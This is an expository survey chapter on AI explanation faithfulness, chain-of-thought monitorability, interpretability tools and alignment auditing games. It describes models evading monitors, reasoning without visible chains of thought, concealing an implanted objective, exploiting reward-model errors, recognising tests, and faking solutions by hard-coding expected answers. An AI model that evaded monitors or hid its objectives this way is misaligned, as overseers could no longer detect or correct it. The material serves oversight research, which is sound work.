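A cue test measures how often a model mentions a cause when that cause changed its answer. A prediction test measures how much explanations help on average, across mostly ordinary cases. The two tests can give very different results. In an invented example, a bank uses a language model to decide on loans. The model judges most applications by income and credit history, and its explanations describe this reasonably well. But if the file contains a note that a staff member referred the applicant, the model approves the loan and never mentions the note. A researcher tests 1,000 pairs of applications, 30 of which involve the note.

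| | Pairs | Correct predictions without explanation | Correct predictions with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 970 | 679 | 776 |
| Note | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 694 | 776 |

The gain over all the pairs is (776 − 694) / (1,000 − 694), or about 27%, which would be a respectable result in the study by Mayne and colleagues. But after the predictor saw the explanation, every prediction that involved the note was wrong, and a cue test that used the note would give a mention rate of zero. The average doesn't show this problem, just as the X-ray model's overall accuracy didn't show the effect of the hospital tag.

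In practice, the prediction test might miss the note. Mayne and colleagues varied only the facts recorded in their datasets, so a cue that the dataset doesn't record would be the same in both applications. In this example, the gain, calculated from the other 970 pairs alone, would be 33%.

The cue test can also make a model's explanations look less faithful than they usually are, because it deliberately selects cases in which something improper or irrelevant swayed the model, and these may be rare in ordinary use. A mention rate of 25% therefore doesn't mean that 75% of a model's explanations are false. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) also report in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* that different measures of faithfulness can give substantially different results for the same self-explanations.

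The prediction test also uses only inputs close to the original. Mayne and colleagues chose questions that differ in no more than two facts because larger differences would require a predictor to know what the model believes about the world as well as how it made the original decision. They reached the same conclusion when they changed this limit. Still, someone deciding whether to release a model mostly worries about inputs unlike those already tested, such as scans from a new hospital or requests from a user trying to misuse it. An explanation that helps predict the model's answer for a patient ten years older may not help with those inputs.

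The predictors were also language models, and the experiment by Levy and colleagues suggests that people may get less out of the same explanations. The models explaining themselves had no obvious reason to misrepresent themselves. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether their findings would hold for a model that had one, and they warn that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

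The results support using the model's explanation as a starting point when a bank has to tell an applicant why they were refused. The bank could catch many misleading explanations by changing the fact given as the reason and rerunning the model.

### What a monitor can catch

Agents write far more than people can read, so developers use other language models to monitor them. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describe such monitors in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. A monitor reviews the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, and can block an action before it causes harm. An agent is monitorable to the extent that monitors can catch its undesirable behaviour. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), effective monitoring can detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions, and unapproved strategies.

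Monitorability is different from faithfulness. A chain of thought is monitorable if it contains enough evidence of misconduct for a monitor to raise an alarm, even if it doesn't fully explain why the agent acted. For example, an agent might leave out many of the things that influenced it but still write that it is going to delete a failing test so that its code appears to work. An otherwise accurate chain of thought could also be useless to the monitor because it omits the one incriminating step.

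When an agent deletes a file, the log of its actions looks the same whether it is tidying up or hiding a mistake, but its chain of thought may reveal which. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, found that the leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. Its tests include interventions, of which cue tests are one type.

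A monitor works on one output at a time, but it serves a different purpose from an explanation for a user. It searches for anticipated kinds of misconduct, and its alarms together provide a record of when the agent misbehaves. Investigators can also reread the transcripts after an incident. A monitor misses misconduct that leaves no trace in the text. In Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, for example, a monitor looking for a mention of the hint would usually have found nothing.

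About forty researchers from rival companies and other organisations warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that monitoring a model's chain of thought is imperfect and may be fragile. They still recommended investing in it alongside other safety methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, thinks technical and commercial pressures could end it. One such pressure is process supervision, in which developers reward a model for good reasoning steps as well as good results. This may make models safer, but it can involve training the chain of thought directly, which may teach a model to write reasoning that looks good regardless of what it then does.

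### Newer models write less of their reasoning

In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported that the new model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The decline appeared mainly in adversarial tests, where researchers encourage a model to evade its monitor, and it meant that a monitor was less likely to detect Astra's attempts to hide something. Astra did commit fewer safety violations overall. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's external use that involves tools.

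TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) describes the argument that followed. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the researchers behind the 2025 warning, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

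Researchers estimate how well a model can reason without writing anything down by finding the hardest tasks it can still do that way. They measure difficulty by how long a task would take a person. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time is between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to forecast that models could pass seven minutes by 2028. AISI's mathematics tests gave a similar result. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Astra solved problems without written steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before got beyond about six minutes.

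These figures weaken METR's argument, which holds only for tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. If a model can do work that takes a person half an hour without writing anything out, it can make many more decisions that don't appear in its chain of thought. But solving a competition problem isn't the same as planning misconduct, and agents often work on tasks that would take people many hours. A model would probably still have to write down at least part of a plan on that scale.

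OpenAI expects the trend to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) examines how well models can reason without written text and how well they can control what they write in their chains of thought. Models reasoned better without text when initial training had made them better at predicting text, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their chains of thought. Pachocki and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post by draganover (2026) on the forum LessWrong, collects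 further evidence for the link with text prediction. This link is a problem for developers because predicting text well is the main aim of a language model's initial training.

Taylor and colleagues report that many properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. For example, newer models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they have difficulty sustaining this over very long texts. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI tested this only by explicitly instructing models and has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use.

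Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model according to how much a reader could learn about its output from its chain of thought, an idea close to simulatability. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model gets no practice at deceiving one. Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose earlier training had made their chains of thought less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three. It is not yet known whether the method works on a model as capable as Astra, or whether developers would accept any loss of performance that came with it.

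*Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers test each model's monitorability and publish the results. Overseers need such tests for every new model, because OpenAI's March 2026 assessment no longer held for the model it released six months later. In Europe, companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. TNW notes that the report must include five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, so that outsiders can assess the work. If a model doesn't write out most of its reasoning, outsiders may have only those inputs and outputs to examine.

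## What research on model internals explains and predicts

When a model writes out little of its reasoning, an overseer with white-box access can still look for that reasoning inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability has produced detailed explanations of single outputs, though each one takes a lot of work and many attempts fail. Researchers have also used a model's internals to predict when it will go wrong, mostly on narrow tasks where they already understood the model's mechanism.

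### Breaking activations into features

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or piece of a word. Interpreting these numbers one at a time rarely works, because the same number can go up for unrelated reasons. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features, ideally with one concept per feature. If x is the activation and f is the list of feature strengths, then

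f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets W and b to make the reconstruction x̂ close to x while keeping almost all of f at zero. The list f is much longer than x, but typically fewer than 1% of its entries are nonzero for any given input.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the model represents cats as (1, 1) and cars as (1, −1). An activation of (3, −3) then means "car" with a strength of 3. The first number alone can't distinguish it from "cat" with a strength of 3, which is (3, 3). The encoder takes half the sum of the two numbers as the cat feature and half their difference as the car feature, which gives 0 and 3. The decoder multiplies (1, −1) by 3 and recovers the original activation. A real autoencoder must learn these directions from data, and it usually has far more features than the activation has numbers.

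The features come without names. To name one, researchers collect the pieces of text that activate it and look for what they have in common. If a feature responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve", it probably represents typing errors.

A list of the features that were active when a model gave an answer is a rough explanation of that answer, but an active feature may have had no effect on it. When a bank's model reads a loan application, a feature for the applicant's surname may be active only because the surname is in the file. A researcher has to suppress the feature and run the model again to find out whether it affected the decision.

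### How often the names are right

Sparse autoencoders commonly have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many for people to name. Researchers therefore ask language models to write the names and other language models to score them. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, November 2026), three interpretability experts checked the results for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B. Each expert spent about two hours labelling features, or pairs of features, by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest of the layer's 16,384 features.

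| Judgment | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| No coherent pattern to explain | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Explanation missed a pattern | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Most of the failures were therefore in the autoencoder, so better explanations wouldn't fix them. The percentages are rough because the labels the classifier added were much less accurate than the experts' hand labels, scoring 0.23 to 0.29 compared with 0.60 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect.

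Automated scores missed many of these failures. A procedure that used only the scores identified 10% of the features that had no coherent pattern, and passed 58% of them as well explained. The experts' sessions, including the classifier's labels, identified 67% to 87%. These comparisons were made against 233 features that one of the paper's authors had labelled with a language model's help, so the standard isn't fully independent.

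A feature's name can be accurate and still not reveal a gap in what the feature responds to. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had a feature of its own. The explanations of both features were faithful, and an expert noticed the gap only by comparing them. If a company built an alarm on a feature for threats of violence, and that feature had a similar gap, the alarm would always miss one kind of threat, and nobody could discover this failure mode by checking the feature's name.

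### Tracing one answer through the network

An attribution graph shows how features combine to produce one output. Anthropic's researchers introduced the method in 2025 in *Circuit Tracing*, and applied it to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. It works roughly as follows:

1. Train a replacement for some of the network's components. The replacement does approximately the same calculations but uses features like those of a sparse autoencoder.
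2. Run the model on one prompt and record which features are active. Add correction terms wherever the replacement differs from the original.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the answer.
4. Discard the small contributions, and group features that appear to have the same role.
5. Suppress or strengthen some of the features in the original model, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

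Without the last step, the graph would be only a plausible explanation. But step 3 treats the model's attention as fixed. Attention determines which earlier words the model draws on at each point, so the graph doesn't explain why the model drew on those words and not others.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph showed two parallel calculations. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Only one number of about the right size ends in 5, so the model answered 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. This explanation was plausible and arithmetically correct, but it was unfaithful because it didn't match the calculations in the graph.

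The graph explains one sum, but it also suggests where to look for errors on others. If the estimate of size were sometimes off, the model would give answers that were wrong by ten but had the correct last digit. The graph doesn't show how often this happens, but someone could find out by testing the model on a few thousand sums, without examining the internals again.

Anthropic's researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also stressed that their published examples were successes, and that even these captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Scientists can accept that success rate because they can choose another prompt when one fails, but it is a serious problem for a company that has to explain one particular decision to the person it affected.

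Other researchers have begun to check the method. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies it to a case where the mechanism was already known. This lets researchers compare the graph with the right answer, which they don't have for a large commercial model.

### Predicting wrong answers from a known mechanism

If researchers know how a model gets a task right, they can check whether it is using the same method on a new input. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used this check to predict which answers would be wrong, working mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta.

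One of their tasks is to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The correct answer is Mary, the name that appears only once before the blank. Earlier research had found that models solve this partly by representing the position of the right name, as first or second. Huang and colleagues located the part of the activation that holds this position. To judge a new answer, their method takes these steps:

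1. Run the model on the new sentence, and note its answer and its internal value for the position.
2. Take an old sentence that the model completed correctly, for instance one about Alice and Bob, and insert the new sentence's internal value for the position.
3. Check whether the model now chooses the name in the corresponding position. If it answered the new sentence with the first name, it should now choose Alice.
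4. Repeat this with many old sentences. The more often the check succeeds, the likelier it is that the model's answer to the new sentence is right.

They call this counterfactual simulation, and they compared it with two simpler methods. One uses the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave its own answer. The other uses a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to tell right answers from wrong ones. The probe in the table below reads the activation at the last word of the prompt and uses no information about how the model solves the task.

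The researchers then changed the inputs in ways that shouldn't matter, such as writing prices in lira instead of dollars. Each score in the table is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For confidence, the table gives the best score from the four versions they tried.

| Task | Change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
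|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | Different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Complete the sentence with a name | Different language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recall a fact | Different worked examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Follow an instruction to avoid a topic | Longer text | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

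Counterfactual simulation was the best method in 8 of the 10 such tests, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of the earlier methods. The price task shows why knowledge of the mechanism matters. On ordinary prices, the probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91. After the change of currency, the probe fell to 0.63, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.86. The probe probably relied on something that accompanied correct answers in dollars but did not help produce them, much as a model can learn to rely on a hospital tag.

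An overseer could use these predictions to decide which outputs to accept. Suppose a method with a score of about 0.86 flags 75% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If a model that is 91% accurate gives 1,000 answers, the method would flag about 68 of the 90 wrong answers and 182 of the 910 right ones. A person would have to recheck 250 answers, most of them correct, but only about 3% of the remaining 750 would be wrong, compared with 9% of the original 1,000.

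In effect, the method finds a failure mode that occurs when the model isn't using its usual internal mechanism. A program can check for this on every input, even though a person can't tell by reading the input. The method also needs no examples of wrong answers, which is useful if failures are rare or hard to collect.

The main weakness of counterfactual simulation is that somebody must already know the mechanism. The exam questions cover subjects from law to abstract algebra and share little except their multiple-choice format. On the original versions of these questions, plain confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation, 0.81 against 0.79. The method is also slow, because it has to run the model again for every old example it uses. An overseer of a general-purpose model could apply it to at most a few important tasks.

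### Proving a limit on the error rate

Understanding a model's mechanism can also yield a guarantee that covers every input. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied small networks trained to pick the largest number from a list. For lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, one can prove a network's accuracy by testing all 16.8 million possible lists. For lists of ten numbers, there are more than a billion billion possible lists, which is too many to test.

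Suppose a researcher finds that the network works by giving most weight to the largest number and copying it. The researcher can then use a proof to check that every larger number gets enough extra weight over every smaller one. That takes about 2,000 comparisons between pairs of numbers, however long the list is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes the model's weights and an explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy on a given distribution. A wrong explanation can make the guarantee weak, but not false. For example, the program might prove that the network is right at least 30% of the time when the true figure is 99%.

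A proof that a model is at least 95% accurate on a distribution means its error rate there is at most 5%, including rare failures that random tests would miss. The strength of the guarantee also measures how faithful the explanation is, which is otherwise hard to judge. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding made proofs shorter.

The method is far from practical use. The networks had a single layer and lacked components that every large language model has, and the researchers learned nothing qualitatively new about these networks from the proofs. The main obstacle is what they call compounding structureless errors. A proof has to assume the worst case for each part of the network that the explanation leaves out.

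Suppose the right answer leads its nearest rival by 5 points, and each unexplained part could reduce that lead by up to 1 point. With four such parts, the lead is still at least 1 and the proof succeeds, but with ten it could fall to −5 and the proof fails. If the ten effects were random and independent, they would typically add up to only about 3 points, so the network would nearly always be right, but a worst-case proof can't assume this. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for guarantees that hold in typical cases. These would be less certain, but a large model has so many unexplained parts that worst-case guarantees may never be useful.

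### Measuring character traits

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as flattery. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can compute one from a written description of the trait. It collects responses that show the trait and responses that don't, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts:

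v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

Developers can then track the trait while the model is in use by measuring how far the model's activations point in this direction. They can also add a multiple of v to the activations to strengthen the trait, or subtract one to suppress it. Later researchers combined several vectors, using ten in total, one for each end of each "Big Five" personality dimension.

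The same measurement can help developers spot a problem before they train a model. Suppose a bank wants to fine-tune its language model on 10,000 recorded conversations with customers. It runs them through the model and finds that the recorded replies lie much further along the flattery direction than the model's own replies to the same customers. Training on these conversations will probably make the model more flattering, so the bank can remove the ones where this gap is largest first.

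This predicts the model's general behaviour before any bad output exists to explain. But it predicts how strong a trait will be, not under what conditions the trait will do harm. The bank also has to decide in advance which traits to measure, because a vector for flattery would not detect a preference for certain surnames.

Strengthening many of a model's features has little effect on its behaviour. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal reports from Anthropic, found that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether strengthening it will change the model's behaviour. This could save developers a lot of trial and error when they repair a model, but it doesn't predict how the model will fail in ordinary use.

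### Translating activations into text

With features and vectors, an overseer can only look for concepts that somebody has already isolated. Newer tools let people ask open questions about an activation or read a prose description of it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. Each oracle started as a copy of the model it would examine.

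To use an oracle, a researcher runs the target model on a prompt and saves some of its activations. The researcher then writes a question to the oracle, such as "Is this sentiment positive?", with a placeholder for each saved activation. At each placeholder, software adds the saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

Here |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two vectors, so the formula rescales the saved activation to the length of the one already there.

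The oracles learned from about a million examples, in which they answered questions about instructions that the target model had received, answered yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicted the words just before or after the point where the activation came from. None of the training activations came from models with hidden behaviours. Even so, when another model had learned to hint at a secret word but never say it, the oracles identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method.

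An oracle is itself a language model, so it can write fluent answers that are wrong. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, describe three problems:

- Hallucination: the oracle invents specific details about what the target model was thinking.
- Vagueness: its answer is so general that nobody could show it to be false.
- Text inversion: it reconstructs the text that the target model was reading and answers from that. It might report that a bank's model was considering an applicant's income merely because the word "income" was in the file.

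Text inversion is the hardest to notice because the answer can be true. But an overseer who already has the text learns nothing about the model's reasoning from that answer.

Bauer and colleagues reduced these problems, mainly by improving the training questions. They had a language model split the target model's chains of thought in two and write questions about the second part. The questions had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on that text. With this and other changes, the oracles' overall score on a new set of tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is guessing, but the oracles still hallucinated frequently.

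Asking an oracle the same question several times and keeping only consistent answers makes the accepted answers more reliable. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Requiring at least 8 of 10 attempts to agree raised accuracy to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. In 1,000 cases, that means about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 and 534. This suits an investigator who wants a few reliable leads, but not a monitor that has to check every output. It also can't catch a mistake that the oracle makes consistently.

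How researchers score an oracle can matter as much as how they train it. Oracles built on one family of models tended to answer "No" to everything. On a test of whether a model was flattering its user, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. An overseer who read only its answers would have missed that the probability it gave to "Yes" was usually higher when "Yes" was correct. Ranking the cases by that probability gave a score of 0.83 on the same scale as the table above.

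In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use a different training method, which needs no questions or answers. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The descriptions became more informative during training, and Anthropic used them to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

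A description can allow a good reconstruction and still be false, because the two models could in principle settle on phrases that help with the reconstruction but mean something else to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithfulness, and they confirmed their main findings by other methods. An overseer should also confirm findings by other methods, such as changing the supposed reason and running the model again.

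Other tools are simpler but don't produce fluent prose. Anthropic's Jacobian lens uses a fixed calculation at each layer to list the concepts that an activation represents. Unlike an oracle, the lens can't elaborate on these concepts, but its list can still include spurious words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that filters out some of these words and more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. They present the result as preliminary.

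### The charge that interpretability rarely predicts

Most of these methods start from an output that already exists. Critics say the field typically explains behaviour after the fact and rarely predicts it. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that the problem is fundamental, because the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes and a person can absorb perhaps a paragraph. On this view, any explanation short enough to understand has to leave out unusual cases, where many of the risks are.

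The commentary also cites studies whose findings did not fully hold on new inputs. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, but those components accounted for less of the model's performance when the researchers changed the task's format slightly. In another study, a neuron in a language model seemed to respond to one clear kind of sentence, but it responded to other kinds in a different set of texts, so the original explanation would have led to wrong predictions about new inputs.

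Some apparent explanations of a model may not depend on what it learned in training. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard statistical analysis appeared to show brain activity related to the people's emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is. One simple check is to apply the same method to an untrained copy of the model. If the resulting explanation is just as convincing, the original one is poor evidence of what the trained model learned.

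Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence against the criticism that interpretability doesn't predict. They changed the format of the inputs, a kind of change that had caused trouble before, and their knowledge of the mechanism still helped them predict errors. They also compared their method with simpler ones, as critics would want. But they used tasks chosen partly because researchers understood them, so their success doesn't resolve the concern about unusual cases that nobody has thought of.

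Others reply that networks are easier to understand than critics suppose. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire in 2026, Cammarata argues that the confusing neurons in early image models mostly resulted from ordinary design problems. Better designs raised the share of interpretable neurons in the last layer of one early model from almost none to 99% to 100%, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata believes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and so may not need sparse autoencoders.

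Understanding most neurons may still not be enough to predict failures. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply on LessWrong, distinguishes explaining why problematic behaviour occurs from anticipating it before anyone has seen it. The post quotes a Goodfire finding that removing the weakest 92% of certain neuron activations increased the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. That figure is an average, and if most of the increase came from a small group of inputs, the discarded activations could be the ones an overseer needed to understand.

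The commentary does recommend representation engineering, a kind of research on internals that looks for meaning in patterns across many neurons and uses those patterns to control a model. Researchers can do this without first working out what each part of the model does. Work on persona vectors takes much the same approach. Many interpretability researchers have also come to doubt that they need to understand the whole network.

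### Full understanding or useful tools

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for an ambitious goal in a 2025 essay. He hoped that researchers could understand the inner workings of AI systems before those systems became overwhelmingly powerful. Supporters of this goal compare such understanding to using a debugger. A programmer can look for a fault by printing a few values at a time, but each printout reveals little and may suggest the wrong cause. A debugger shows the program's whole state, and the programmer often discovers several false assumptions at once.

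The case for studying model internals is strongest when two explanations predict the same behaviour. A model might behave well in tests because it has no inclination to misbehave, or because it recognises the tests. More tests of the same kind won't show which is true, but a sufficiently complete account of the model's internals would. Supporters of this research also expect deep understanding to remain useful for future models, while tricks that work on today's models may fail without warning.

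Researchers cannot easily tell when their understanding of a model is complete. To be certain that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive, an overseer would have to rule one out in every part of the network, including the parts nobody has explained. Networks can also compensate when a researcher disables a component, which makes it hard to tell what that component normally does. Supporters of this research accept that current methods fall far short by strict measures, and see this as a reason to keep working on them.

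Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped treating complete understanding of models as its main goal in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing a measurable task that bears on a real safety problem, then trying the simplest method that might work. The team came to this view after spending much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations, without being able to tell how useful a given improvement was. They learned more by making predictions and testing them. For example, they expected a classifier built on a few interpretable features to generalize better to unfamiliar data, and it mostly didn't.

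Anthropic's existing alignment tests had found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. This gave them a better estimate of how often the model would misbehave, and they didn't need to understand the whole network to get it. That estimate matters more for a decision about release than an explanation of any single answer.

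The pragmatic approach depends on suspecting a problem in advance. In this example, the researchers already suspected that the model could recognise tests, so they knew which direction to look for. Supporters of full understanding hope to discover problems nobody suspects, which are hard to represent in a task with a measurable result. The two approaches can share methods and findings, so the dispute is mostly about how to divide money and researchers between them.

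Anthropic has since moved in the pragmatic direction too. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that its interpretability team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

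Lindsey attributes the change partly to the decline in written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without a chain of thought, and OpenAI reported a similar improvement in GPT-6 Astra. Another reason is a growing number of incidents in which investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

These priorities involve both explaining individual outputs and understanding failure modes. A monitor that reads activations, like one that reads chains of thought, checks one output at a time for anticipated kinds of misconduct. In a root-cause investigation, researchers start from one bad output and try to find what in the context or the training produced it. The cause may reveal other situations where the model would do the same.

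Tools that translate activations into text have made the most progress, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on them. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

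## Audits of models with implanted behaviours

Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in an ordinary language model, so if a search finds nothing, researchers can't tell whether the model is sound or the search was poor. To avoid this problem, they can run an auditing game, in which they train a particular bad behaviour into a model and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. The game tests alignment audits, which are open-ended searches of a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. It extends to language models the approach Adebayo and colleagues used with hospital tags and image classifiers.

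Auditors have found many of the implanted behaviours in these audits and missed many others. They have usually done best by trying many different inputs. Looking inside the model has helped mainly when it suggested what to try next.

### A model that hid its objective

In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams a model that had learned to exploit the errors of a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training and a replication of it on the openly available Llama 3.3 70B. The developers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 such errors. According to these documents, reward models favour, for example, recipes with chocolate and answers that end by recommending a film. The developers then trained the model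 to write such answers, and finally to conceal why it did so.

In one test conversation, an answer about photosynthesis gave a figure both as 3.5% and as odds of 1:28, and ended by recommending documentaries. The user asked why. Before the concealment training, the rebuilt model blamed both habits on errors in reward models. Afterwards, it said the odds were a helpful way to express probabilities and the documentaries were valuable suggestions. Someone who saw only this conversation would have little reason to doubt that explanation. To discover the objective, an auditor has to notice odd habits in many unrelated answers and work out what they have in common.

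*AuditBench* (2026), a later paper on auditing tools, reports that three of the four teams succeeded. The rebuilt model was harder to catch from its outputs. In the original game, asking the model to continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person revealed something about the reward errors in 11.4% of samples, but the same method almost never worked on the rebuilt model. A sparse autoencoder contained a feature that was active when the model exploited several of the errors. But the feature also responded to text about chemistry and technology, and the researchers already knew which answers to examine, so they don't know whether it would have helped an auditor who didn't.

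### Auditors that are themselves AI

A human team can play a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic described three AI agents that can play the same game repeatedly from the same starting point.

The first agent investigated the model from the human game. It found the objective in 13% of runs, and often stuck to its early ideas. When Anthropic ran many copies and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so these figures may overstate how well it would do on other models.

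The second agent started with a description of a behaviour and wrote a test to measure how often a model showed it. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

The first two agents worked on different models, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. Still, like the earlier experiments with people, the difference between 13% and 88% suggests that a failure is much easier to measure once somebody has said what it is.

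### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A single auditing game can't show which tools are generally useful, because a tool may happen to suit that game's flaw. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in nearly every conversation. Others are rarer. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the tests' expected answers into its code.

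The researchers implanted each behaviour by training models either on conversations that showed it or on invented documents that described it. Without further training, the models trained on conversations admitted the behaviour on about 9% of test prompts, while those trained on documents admitted it on about 51%. The researchers then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The milder one trains a model to imitate answers with the admissions removed. The stronger one, KTO, also uses the admissions as examples of what to avoid. Combining each implanting method with each concealment method gives four versions of each behaviour.

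An AI investigator then questioned each model, kept a log of its hypotheses, and finally named up to ten possible hidden behaviours. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The investigator either only talked to the model or also had one of 12 tools. The researchers ran each of these 13 configurations 16 times per model, for a total of 11,648 runs.

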